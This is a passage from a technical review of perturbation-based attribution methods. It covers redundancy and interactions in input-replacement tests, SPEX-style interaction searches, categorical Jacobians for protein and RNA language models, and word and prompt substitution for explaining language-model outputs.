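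The output falls to 0 only if x1 and x3 both become 0. Given x2 = 1, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5, so replacing them together gives a score of 0.05. Drawing both from their marginal distributions instead gives 0.25.

When saturation affects a single input, a large enough replacement can get past the flat region, but here no replacement of one position can. This could also happen in a film review that contains both "terrible" and "awful". If either word is enough to make the classifier call the review negative, replacing only one of them leaves the prediction negative.

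Other inputs can reveal this kind of redundancy. At (1, 1, 0), x3 no longer keeps the sum at 1, and x1 scores 0.1. Averaged over the data, x1 scores 0.09 and x3 scores 0.25. But a column with an exact copy scores zero on every input, so averaging doesn't help.

### Exclusive-or and cancellation

Suppose the output is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, a and b. Replacing a flips the output half the time, so the average output after replacement is 0.5. If the original output was 1, the signed effect of a (the original output minus this average) is +0.5. If it was 0, the effect is −0.5. Each case makes up half the data, so the signed effects average to zero. The squared score is 0.5 for every input, so it doesn't cancel.

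Signed effects average to zero over the data for every model, because a correct conditional sampler leaves the overall distribution of outputs unchanged. Zhu and Apley note that Shapley values also average to zero, so analysts usually average their absolute values or squares.

Exclusive-or is harder because the signed effects still cancel when the analyst looks at one value at a time. For x1 + x3, the signed effect of x3 is +0.5 on every input with x3 = 1. For exclusive-or, the effect of a on inputs with a = 1 is +0.5 when b is 0 and −0.5 when b is 1, so the average is again zero.

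The curve of accumulated local effects is flat for the same reason. Moving a from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when b is 0 and lowers it by 1 when b is 1. Zhu and Apley's main measure adds up the changes along many separate paths through the data, without averaging them first, and takes the variance over all the resulting curves, so that opposite effects both count.

### Replacing several positions together

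Group replacement draws new values for several positions jointly, given the remaining positions. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, replacing both turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) half the time. The pair then scores 0.5 in the model x1 + x3, although each position scores zero when replaced alone. Every altered input is still realistic.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 8,645 hourly records from a bicycle-rental scheme. They compared the joint score of temperature, humidity and season with the sum of the three separate scores. Both were small overnight, but during the day, and especially in the evening rush hour, the joint score was much larger than the sum. The gap was almost the same for temperature and season alone, but much smaller for the two pairs that included humidity. This is probably because temperature and season each limit which values of the other are plausible, so when only one of them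 is replaced along with humidity, the one left unchanged restricts its replacement values.

A joint score can exceed the sum of the single scores even when the positions share no information. For x1 + x3 at (1, 1, 1), the single scores are 0.1 and 0.5, but the joint score is 0.7, because the output sometimes falls by 2 and squaring counts a fall of 2 four times as much as a fall of 1. Averages over the data are more reliable. If the positions are independent given the rest, the average joint score can't exceed the sum of the average single scores, by an inequality that Zhu and Apley cite from sensitivity analysis. An average joint score above that sum therefore indicates shared information.

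One weakness of group scores is that adding an input the network ignores can raise them. In x1 + x3 with c = 0.9, x1 scores 0.1 alone, but x1 and x2 together score 0.5. The score rises by 0.4 because x2 is no longer kept, so it can't be used to predict x1. Crediting x2 with the increase is the same mistake that occurs in attributions based on conditional Shapley values.

A group can also score close to zero when its members' effects cancel in the data. Zhu and Apley describe a model that adds two columns with a strong negative correlation. If each has a variance of 1 and the correlation is −0.99, their sum has a variance of 0.02, so the average joint score is 0.04. The model still responds strongly to each column, which would matter if someone later changed only one of them.

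Sampling is also less efficient. For the pair that scores 0.05 in the model h, ten draws miss the change 60% of the time, and the analyst needs 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Choosing which groups to test

An input with *n* positions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups: 7 for three positions, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100. Zintgraf and colleagues (2016) write that they would ideally remove every subset of pixels, but that this is infeasible. Testing only pairs leaves 4,950 groups for 100 positions, which takes 495,000 forward passes at 100 draws per pair.

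For images, the simplest shortcut is to replace windows of adjacent pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that replacing even a single pixel had a measurable effect on a classifier, but it was hard to make sense of which pixels counted for or against a class. Larger windows gave smoother maps but very large ones blurred them, so they compromised on ten-pixel windows. The maps for large windows also differed from averages of the maps for small ones, as one would expect if nearby pixels were partly redundant. Windows don't help when the redundant parts are far apart, such as two mentions of a name in different paragraphs.

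In tabular data, an analyst can group columns that predict one another well. This helps when the redundancy is in the data, but not when it is inside the model. In h, for example, x1 and x3 are independent, so a method based on correlations would never pair them.

Successive elimination uses the model's outputs to choose the groups. The analyst replaces the position with the smallest effect, keeps it replaced, and looks for the next position whose replacement adds least. With 100 positions, this takes at most 5,050 group tests. Zintgraf and colleagues describe a similar method by Zhou and colleagues, which removes segments of an image one after another while the classification stays correct. The result is a small set of positions that is enough to preserve the output, but there may be several such sets. In h, removing x1 first makes x3 appear to be the only position that matters, and removing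 x3 first does the same for x1, so the search is worth repeating from different starting points.

### Searching for interactions in language models

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search among many more groups by assuming that only a few of them matter. They replace words, sentences or image patches with a mask token and record the model's output. If S is the set of positions left unmasked, the output f(S) has an exact expansion

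f(S) = Σ_T F(T)·(−1)^|S∩T|

with one coefficient F(T) for each group T. The sign is positive if S contains an even number of the group's positions and negative if it contains an odd number. The table gives the coefficients for three functions of two bits, both originally 1, where masking a bit sets it to 0.

| Function | Constant | First bit | Second bit | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | −½ | −½ | 0 |
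| OR | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| Exclusive-or | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |

The pair's coefficient is zero for the sum, where the bits act separately, and non-zero for the other two functions, where they interact.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the outputs yield sums of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient. To find which group of positions that coefficient belongs to, SPEX reverses the masking at some positions and measures the sum again. The coefficient changes sign if the reversed positions include an odd number of the group's members. An error-correcting code determines which positions to reverse, so the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For 100 positions, finding interactions among up to five takes about 20,000 forward passes, although there are about 75 million groups of five.

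The researchers tested whether a few coefficients could predict a model's output for new random masks. On long film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX explained up to 20% more of the variation than methods that score each position separately.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered it incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate almost to zero.

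This is good evidence that replacing only the highest-scoring word can miss other words that an answer depends on. It is weaker evidence that the answer depends on those four words as a group, because the researchers don't report results for replacing only "pulling" and "lever", or other sets of four words.

SPEX masks input positions, whereas a conditional test would replace them with plausible text. SPEX randomly masks about half the positions at a time, so its coefficients describe how the model responds to heavily masked text and may not describe its response to a small, realistic edit.

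Results from several recent models support the assumption that few interactions matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's outputs for all masked versions of an input. For 20 positions, 3% of the possible groups is still over 31,000. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which interactions must be sparse, including that the network does not use interactions among very many positions.

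Heavy redundancy violates that condition. If any one of ten words is enough to produce the output, the function is an OR of ten bits. Its expansion has 1,024 coefficients, and all except the constant have a size of 1/1,024. A random mask hides all ten words only once in 1,024 tries, so the outputs SPEX samples would be almost constant, and it could easily miss all ten words.

### Cheaper searches and their assumptions

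*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of forward passes about tenfold by training an ensemble of decision trees to predict the language model's output from the mask, then calculating the coefficients from the trees. Trees learn quickly when an important group contains smaller groups that are also important. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, dropping one member from an important group left another important group over 80% of the time.

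Exclusive-or doesn't have this structure, because only the pair has a non-zero coefficient. A tree normally grows by choosing the split that most improves its predictions, but splitting on either bit alone doesn't improve them. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when the important groups don't contain important subgroups.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also train trees, but their method, ProxySHAP, can add a correction that estimates what the trees missed. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction becomes noisy for large groups. For interactions among up to *k* of *n* positions, they recommend it only when *n* is below 30 or the number of masks is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. With 100 positions and groups of three, that means far more than 10,000 masks.

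Modelling interactions isn't always worth the computation. In a search for the attention heads that a model uses for arithmetic, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a method that ignores interactions did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX, which models them, did with 500, though ProxySPEX was given only a tenth of its usual number of evaluations.

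It is also hard to check whether the groups are right. On one question-answering dataset, SPEX often selected the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations are flat lists, so they can't confirm how the sentences interact. The annotations also record what a person needs to answer the question, and the model may have used something else.

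A negative interaction between two positions doesn't always mean they are redundant. To calculate the interaction, an analyst can take the output with both present, subtract the output with each one alone, and add the output with neither. Kang and colleagues interpret a negative result as redundancy, for example between different parts of a dog in a photograph. This works for OR, which gives −1, but exclusive-or gives −2 even though its two bits aren't redundant.

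### Telling the causes apart

Comparing single and group scores can show which cause produced a zero. The table gives an example of each cause at (1, 1, 1). The partner is the position that the analyst replaces together with the one under test.

| Example | Conditional score, alone | Marginal score, alone | Marginal score, partner alone | Marginal score, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 in x1 + x3, partner x1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
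| x1 in x1 + x3 with x2 an exact copy, partner x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 in min(1, x1 + x3), partner x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the network doesn't use a position, adding it to a group never changes the group's marginal score, as in the first row. In the second row, a zero conditional score and a positive marginal score suggest that the other columns determine x1. In the last row, each position scores zero alone but the pair's score is nonzero, so the network must use both.

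The same pairs have conditional scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05. All are positive, so they can't distinguish an ignored position from a redundant one. The marginal scores can, but in a real network they may reflect extrapolation. A safer way to confirm redundancy is to replace the partner with a realistic substitute, keep it there, and then replace the position under test. In h, x1 has no effect while x3 is 1, but changing x1 from 1 to 0 lowers the output when x3 is 0.

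This check isn't possible for exact copies, because no realistic input gives the two columns different values. A conditional test of the pair can show that the network uses at least one of them. To find out which, the analyst has to run the network on off-distribution inputs in which the copies differ.

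## Substituting every residue in a protein sequence

Each residue in a protein has only 19 alternatives, so an analyst can try them all instead of drawing substitutes at random. If none of the 19 changes an output, then for that sequence the output doesn't functionally depend on the residue, and the lack of change can't be due to unlucky draws.

A protein language model learns by masked prediction, in which it predicts hidden residues in millions of natural sequences from the residues left visible. Given a sequence, the model outputs 20 logits at each position, one for each amino acid.

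The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape in which residues far apart along the chain can touch. When a mutation changes one of two touching residues, the protein may keep working only if the other changes too, so the pair tends to vary together across related proteins. Biologists call this co-evolution and have long used it to predict which residues touch. Learning the same pattern improves a network's predictions of masked residues, because each residue in such a pair helps to predict the other.

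### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, looked for these pairs by making every possible substitution and recording the logits at every position. If f(j, b) is the logit of amino acid b at position j, their categorical Jacobian is

J(i, a, j, b) = f(j, b) with residue i set to a − f(j, b) for the original sequence.

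For example, J(30, valine, 5, leucine) is the change in the logit of leucine at position 5 when valine replaces the residue at position 30. For a protein with L residues, the full table has L × 20 × L × 20 entries, or 16 million for 200 residues. Setting a residue to its original value changes nothing, so computing the table takes 19L forward passes plus one for the original sequence, or 3,801 for 200 residues.

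An older approach substitutes two residues at once and compares the effect with those of the two single substitutions. A protein of 200 residues has about 7.2 million possible double substitutions. Zhang and colleagues avoid testing them by pairing a changed input position with an output position, and report that single substitutions are enough to recover the residue pairs.

### From the table to a contact map

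To predict contacts, Zhang and colleagues reduce the table to one score for each pair of positions.

They first centre each 20-by-20 block by subtracting averages over a and over b. Averaging over b removes any amount that a substitution adds to all the logits at a position, which wouldn't affect the probabilities. Averaging over a removes the influence of the original residue as a reference point. To see why, suppose each logit is a sum of pairwise terms:

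f(j, b) = h(j, b) + Σᵢ W(i, xᵢ, j, b)

Substituting a at position i changes only one term, so J(i, a, j, b) = W(i, a, j, b) − W(i, xᵢ, j, b). W(i, xᵢ, j, b) is the same for every a, so centring removes it and leaves the centred W. The method therefore recovers the couplings of such a model exactly. Biologists fit models of this form, called Potts models, to alignments of related proteins, which lets Zhang and colleagues compare the two sets of couplings directly.

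However, centring can hide part of a dependence. Suppose all 19 substitutions at a position lower one logit by 1. The squared changes add up to 19 before centring, but subtracting the mean over all 20 residues reduces the sum to 0.95, because the substitutes have the same effect and only the original residue differs.

Next they symmetrise the table by averaging J(i, a, j, b) with J(j, b, i, a). Contacts have no direction, but the network's output at j can respond strongly to residue i while its output at i barely responds to residue j. They then take the Frobenius norm of each block, which gives one number, S(i, j), for each pair.

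The last step is the average product correction. Some positions have high scores with almost every other position, which makes it hard to pick out their specific partners. The correction subtracts the score that one would expect from these general tendencies:

corrected S(i, j) = S(i, j) − (average score of i × average score of j) / overall average

Suppose the overall average is 1. A score of 9 between two positions that each average 3 becomes 0, while a score of 5 between two positions that each average 1 becomes 4. The correction is useful for finding contacts, but it lowers the scores of the positions with the most influence on the network's outputs. To measure dependence, an analyst should use the table before symmetrising or correcting it.

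### How it differs from the two main tests

The categorical Jacobian is a table of finite differences, not derivatives, despite its name. Each entry records the effect of a complete substitution. Zhang and colleagues also tried small steps, shifting a residue's numerical code in the input only slightly toward that of another amino acid. The step size makes no difference in a Potts model, but in ESM-2, the protein language model they studied, small steps barely changed the output. Contact predictions improved as the steps grew and were best with complete substitutions.

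Apart from the centring, this resembles uniform replacement. It gives all the amino acids equal weight, including those that would almost never occur in that context, so it isn't conditional replacement either. The invented numbers below show how much the weighting can matter. The original residue is leucine, and for simplicity only four amino acids are possible.

| Amino acid | Probability given the other residues | Change in a logit | Squared change |
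|---|---|---|---|
| Leucine | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Isoleucine | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Valine | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Proline | 0.01 | −3 | 9 |

With equal weights the average squared change is 2.3, and proline accounts for 98% of it. With the conditional probabilities the average is 0.12.

An analyst can compute both scores from the same forward passes, plus one extra pass per position to get the weights. In the extra pass, the position is masked and the network estimates the probability of each amino acid there. These probabilities are the weights. For 200 residues, this adds 200 passes to the original 3,800.

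### Dependence, co-evolution and contact

Zhang and colleagues tested their contact maps on 1,431 proteins of 200 to 600 residues. For each protein, they took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs more than 24 residues apart in the chain and calculated the precision, which is the share of those pairs that lay within 10 ångströms (a millionth of a millimetre) of each other in the experimental structure. The average precision was 0.80 for the categorical Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, 0.67 for a pairwise linear model fitted to each protein's relatives, and 0.87 for a contact predictor that used ESM-2's attention and was trained on known structures.

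Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the calculation on 1,412 of these proteins. The 3-billion-parameter model gave better maps than the 8-million-parameter one for nearly all of them. All the proteins had more than 1,000 sequences in their alignments, so they are unusually favourable cases for any method that relies on co-evolution.

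These scores measure how well the maps predict contact, which is different from both co-evolution and the network's dependence on its input.

| Question | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the output at position j depend on residue i? | The unprocessed table of substitutions |
| Did the two residues co-evolve? | An alignment of related proteins |
| Do they touch? | An experimental structure |

Two touching residues may show no co-evolution because neither varies among the protein's relatives. Two residues may also co-evolve without touching, for example because both help bind the same molecule.

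The network's output can depend on residues outside the predicted contact. Zhang and colleagues masked all of a protein except two 11-residue segments, then gradually unmasked the residues beside them until ESM-2's trained contact predictor recovered the contact between the segments. In the starch-binding protein SusD, the contact was absent with 13 extra residues on each outer side and fully present with 14. Among the segment pairs whose contact was recovered, 64% to 82% had a similar jump, depending on the distance between the segments. The inputs were heavily masked, so the jumps may be less common in complete sequences.

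A network can also predict contacts that don't exist. Cells make shortened versions of some proteins, including a version of myoglobin that lacks two helices. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, gave the remaining chain almost the same shape as in the full protein, leaving exposed the water-repelling residues that the missing helices would have covered. The real chain probably doesn't hold this shape, although Zhang and colleagues had no experimental structure to confirm that. The contacts inferred from ESM-2 could therefore be wrong even if we measure accurately what its predictions depend on.

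A poor contact map may mean that the network never learned the contacts, or that its outputs depend mainly on other residues. The processing may also have removed real dependence. The original table is still correct in all these cases, because each entry is the actual change in a logit after one substitution.

### Reading contacts from attention

If the aim is only to predict contacts, using attention weights is much faster. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, ranked ESM-2's attention heads by how well their weights predicted contacts in ten proteins with known structures. Averaging the weights of the ten best heads then gave a contact map for any new protein in a single forward pass. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this was about 1,600 times as fast as the categorical Jacobian on one set of proteins.

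The main comparison excluded proteins that the networks might have memorised. Thorstenson began with 553 structures released from September 2022 onwards, after ESM-2's training data was collected, and removed those with close relatives in a large sequence database. Of the 56 left, 39 were long enough. Thorstenson used ten of these to choose the heads and the other 29 to calculate the precisions below.

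| Model | Best single head | Average of ten heads | Categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.396 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 0.347 | 0.463 | 0.369 |
| ESM-1b | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.289 |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.354 | 0.418 | 0.359 |

ProtT5-XL lacks the necessary logits, so Thorstenson instead measured how far each substitution moved the hidden vectors. For ESM-2, where both the logit and hidden-vector versions were available, their precisions for individual proteins had a correlation of at least 0.95.

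The 650-million-parameter model's categorical Jacobian scored 0.733 on 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' set, about 36 points higher than on the new proteins. The average of the ten heads scored about 30 points lower on the new proteins. Thorstenson treats both drops as upper limits on the effect of memorisation, because the new proteins may also be harder. The comparison used a stricter definition of contact than Zhang and colleagues, so its figures aren't directly comparable with their 0.80.

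The advantage of the averaged heads was statistically significant for all four models, but it was measured on a single set of 29 proteins. The filter removed only proteins with similar sequences, and some of the remaining proteins may share a fold with proteins in the training data.

This is good evidence that a few heads predict contacts better than the categorical Jacobian does. It doesn't show that the heads measure dependence better, because Thorstenson chose them for their agreement with known contacts. A head that matched the contacts perfectly would have ranked first even if it had no effect on the network's output.

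Both methods identified contacts poorly on ProGen2-xlarge, which predicts each residue from the earlier ones only. The precision was 0.112 for the averaged heads and 0.056 for the hidden-vector version of the Jacobian. These low values mean that most of the pairs with the largest measured responses weren't in contact, not that ProGen2's predictions ignore the earlier residues.

### RNA models and a four-letter alphabet

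RNA has only four common bases, so trying every substitution takes 3L forward passes, plus one for the original sequence. In *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL*, Teng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that the categorical Jacobian was too noisy for RNA models. They attribute this to the small alphabet, which gives each pair of positions only 16 entries in the table, compared with 400 for a protein.

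Teng and colleagues' alternative, REDIAL, makes the same substitutions but measures the change in each position's final embedding, which has 640 channels in the RNA model StructRFM. They rescale each channel to have mean 0 and variance 1 along the sequence, because a few large channels would otherwise dominate. They then subtract the original embeddings, take the norm over substitutions and channels, and apply the average product correction.

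In a 34-base RNA that folds back on itself into a hairpin, changing base 11 clearly changed the model's output at base 22, which it pairs with. In a perfectly regular hairpin, base 11 would pair with base 24, but unpaired bases in this RNA shift the pairing by two.

The larger embedding reduces noise but changes what the method measures, because an embedding can change without changing the logits. If the output layer were linear, four logits could respond to at most four independent directions out of 640. REDIAL can therefore detect an effect on the network's internal state that does not change its prediction.

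On five RNAs with known co-evolution, REDIAL recovered most of the couplings that a standard analysis found in alignments, but both methods missed many contacts in the experimental structures. Teng and colleagues compared StructRFM with an older model, RNA-FM, on 533 RNAs. StructRFM's maps agreed better with the experimental structures for almost every RNA, although both models did poorly on most RNAs longer than 60 bases.

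StructRFM's developers masked both partners of predicted base pairs together during training. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that StructRFM's clearer maps may reflect this added information instead of co-evolution the model learned from the sequences.

They also used REDIAL to look for memorisation in RhoFold+, which predicts three-dimensional structures from RNA-FM's embeddings. REDIAL found no couplings in RNA-FM for either of the two RNAs they tested. RhoFold+ still correctly predicted the structure of the first, HIV-1 TAR, which has many published structures but no useful variation among the related sequences that RhoFold+ found. For the second, a stretch of messenger RNA with no published structure, RhoFold+ predicted a straight chain, although earlier experiments and energy calculations indicate that this RNA folds.

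Teng and colleagues conclude that RhoFold+ had memorised the first structure. That is plausible, but they chose the two RNAs deliberately. They also applied REDIAL only to RNA-FM, so the blank maps don't show how RhoFold+'s output depends on the bases. A more direct test would be to change a base in HIV-1 TAR so that it can no longer pair, then run RhoFold+ again. If the predicted structure stayed the same, the case for memorisation would be much stronger.

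### Renaming the amino acids

The resemblance between the categorical Jacobian and a Potts model suggests that protein language models find contacts through co-evolution. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this by renaming the amino acids with the same one-to-one rule in every sequence of a family. For example, every leucine might become tryptophan and every tryptophan glycine. Two positions that varied together before the change still do afterwards.

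A Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences must therefore predict the same contacts. One way to fit it is to add the same small constant to each diagonal entry of the alignment's covariance matrix, then invert the matrix. Renaming reorders the rows and columns within each position's block in the same way. The inverse has the same reordering, which doesn't change the norm of any block.

Batra and Keluskar measured what share of a model's L/2 highest-scoring pairs stayed the same after the amino acids were renamed. In one version, any amino acid could replace any other. In the other, the new amino acid had to be chemically similar to the old one, so five of the 20 stayed unchanged.

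| Model | Any amino acid | Similar amino acids only |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, categorical Jacobian | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| ESM-2, trained contact predictor | 0.028 | 0.793 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Potts model | 1 | 1 |

The ESM-2 results are averages over nine proteins for the 650-million-parameter model. Larger versions did no better when any replacement was possible. On the protein ubiquitin, renaming reduced the precision of ESM-2's map from 0.737 to 0.053, while the precision of the Potts model's map stayed at 0.316.

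In the protein cytochrome c, renaming with similar amino acids changed 76 of 104 residues and preserved 70% of the predicted pairs. Random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved about 1%, so the number of changed residues doesn't explain the difference between the two versions. In protein G, however, renaming with similar amino acids preserved only 7%.

The trained contact predictor also failed on the renamed sequences, which suggests that ESM-2 itself responded differently to them. The collapse therefore doesn't mean that the categorical Jacobian measured ESM-2's dependence wrongly. A renamed sequence is a new input, and the dependence found at one input may not hold at another.

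Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contact maps can't prove that a network computes contacts from co-evolution. They are right if this means calculating contacts from an alignment, but ESM-2 receives only one sequence. Zhang and colleagues propose that it stores the co-evolution of many short motifs and looks up the relevant ones using the residues it receives. Renaming the residues would break that lookup, so their explanation also predicts the collapse.

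The comparison also gives the Potts model an advantage, since Batra and Keluskar refitted it to the renamed sequences but didn't retrain ESM-2. They acknowledge that a network trained on renamed sequences might pass. It probably would, because the letters have no meaning before training.

Renamed proteins are also off-distribution inputs. Batra and Keluskar infer that unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation for the falling overlap, because ESM-2's average log-probability for the residues stopped falling once they had renamed six amino acids, while the overlap kept falling, from 0.354 to 0.015. But the log-probability may level off because the network is already predicting the residues very badly, even if the sequences keep becoming less natural.

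The MSA Transformer result is harder to explain by a failed lookup alone, because the network receives the whole alignment. The renamed alignment still contains the information needed to find the contacts, and the Potts model finds them. MSA Transformer no longer finds most of them, so its contact predictions must depend on which amino acids appear as well as on how they vary together.

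## Replacing text in prompts and in a model's reasoning

A protein has only 20 possible residues at each position, but a text can have any of tens of thousands of tokens at each position, and the number of possible sentences is unlimited. An analyst can't test every substitute for a piece of text and has to choose some, usually with the help of a language model. When the text is reasoning that a model wrote before its answer, the same model can write the substitutes.

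### Input marginalisation

Early tests on text erased a token by replacing it with zeros or a padding token. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, objected that this creates off-distribution inputs. In their example, a classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, which makes the comma look like evidence of positive sentiment.

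Their alternative is to mask the token and use BERT to get the probability of every vocabulary token v at that position. They then average the classifier's output over these substitutes:

p(y | x−i) = Σᵥ p(v | x−i) · p(y | v, x−i)

The word's score is its weight of evidence, with this average as the probability after replacement.

Consider two invented reviews, "I laughed from start to finish. It was great" and "I saw it on Tuesday. It was great." Suppose the classifier reads only the last word, and only three words are possible there.

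| Last word | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Probability of the word in the first review | Probability of the word in the second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| long | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| awful | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The averaged output is 0.90 for the first review and 0.56 for the second, so "great" scores 1.1 in the first and 3.9 in the second. The classifier uses the word the same way in both reviews, but the word scores lower in the first because the sentence about laughing already predicts it.

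The same thing probably happened in Kim and colleagues' results. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in their examples fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score of "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. The classifier hadn't changed, but the new BERT could presumably predict these words better. Kim and colleagues consider the lower scores more reasonable because the words express no sentiment. The words are indeed neutral, but that doesn't show that the classifier ignored them.

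Trying every token would take 30,522 forward passes per position. Dropping tokens with a probability below 0.00001 left 791 on average, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. Keeping the 1,000 most probable tokens at every position did slightly worse (0.9958), because some positions have many more plausible tokens than others.

### Deleting, masking and rewriting a prompt

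Prompts for chat models can be long, so analysts often replace whole sentences instead of individual words. Deleting a sentence is easiest, but it moves all later text to earlier positions and can change the task. For example, if a prompt asks about "the third item" in a list, deleting the second item changes which item is third.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on models' explanations of their own answers, cites evidence that changes in spacing, capitalisation and punctuation can affect a model's answers. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. An analyst should therefore run the original prompt many times, both unchanged and with a few harmless edits, to learn how much the answers vary anyway. A deleted sentence matters only if deleting it changes the answers more than that.

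Replacing text with mask tokens or end-of-sequence tokens can preserve the prompt's length, but it makes the prompt unnatural. Kim and colleagues didn't use BERT's mask token as a substitute because it never appeared in their classifiers' training data. End-of-sequence tokens do appear in chat models' training data, but not normally in the middle of a question.

The remaining option is to have another language model write a fluent substitute. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested both this and replacement with end-of-sequence tokens on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems, then measured how evenly each method credited the relevant ones. Coverage, their measure, is the fraction of relevant sentences whose credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share.

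Fluent substitutes had higher coverage than end-of-sequence tokens for all four models, but only by 0.005 to 0.047. Either the end-of-sequence tokens did little harm here or the substitutes weren't much more natural. The experiment didn't include plain deletion.

Fluent text can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that synthetic text may contain patterns that a model exploits, such as those that lead some models to prefer their own writing.

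Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that altered prompts, especially unnatural ones, can make a model refuse to answer. If the analyst measures the probability of the original answer, a refusal looks like strong dependence on whatever was removed. They cite earlier work for this but give no refusal rates, so it is hard to know how often refusals distort scores. A simple precaution is to count refusals separately from changed answers.

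Commercial chat models often return text without probabilities, and each query with an altered prompt costs money. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to recognise which belong together. A second network picks the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the response. After training, the method needs no further queries to the chat model. But the paper describes the method as observational, and a prompt sentence can match a response closely without having influenced it.

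### Answers that the model already knows

Suppose a prompt reads "Paris is the capital of France. What is the capital of France?" If the model answers "Lyon" when the first "Paris" is changed to "Lyon", its answer functionally depends on that word. Deleting the first sentence won't reveal this dependence, because the model learned the fact in training and will still answer "Paris". Conditional replacement of "Paris" will probably miss it too, since a masked language model will nearly always predict "Paris" again.

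This is the same redundancy as in "1 OR 1", except that one copy of the fact is in the model's weights, where changing the prompt can't remove it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which models still predicted a text's sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed it, and answered questions whose prompts lacked the necessary information.

If a model gives the same answer after a sentence is removed from its prompt, the sentence wasn't necessary for that answer, so they go too far in concluding that tests that remove parts of the input are not suitable for large language models. But the result doesn't show that the model would ignore the sentence whatever its content. One way to avoid this problem is to test with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, which the model can't have learned.

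Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest that an answer that stays the same after words are removed can count against the explanation that the model relied on those words. Redundancy weakens this inference too, because a model could have taken "Paris" from the prompt even if it could have answered without it.

### Training on the inputs used for testing

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) propose making masked inputs a normal part of training. Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct text after mask tokens have replaced a random share of it. They score an input token by how much the output's logit drops when that token is masked. They argue that this score reflects learned behaviour instead of extrapolation, because the model has seen masked text throughout its training.

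This is a sensible remedy for off-distribution masks. The developers report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But it can't help explain a model already trained in the ordinary way.

It also leaves some older problems unsolved. The output for a masked token approximates an average over plausible tokens, so a word that is predictable from its context still gets little credit. The score also uses a single logit, so it can include changes that all the logits share.

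Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the model was trained to handle. When each token's score is the measured effect of masking it, the scores automatically predict the effect of masking any single token. They can fail to predict the effect of masking two redundant tokens together.

### Resampling a step of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. To test whether a sentence in it matters, an analyst can delete that sentence and everything after it, then have the model continue from there many times. The replacement sentences come from exactly the right conditional distribution given the earlier text, because the same model wrote the original.

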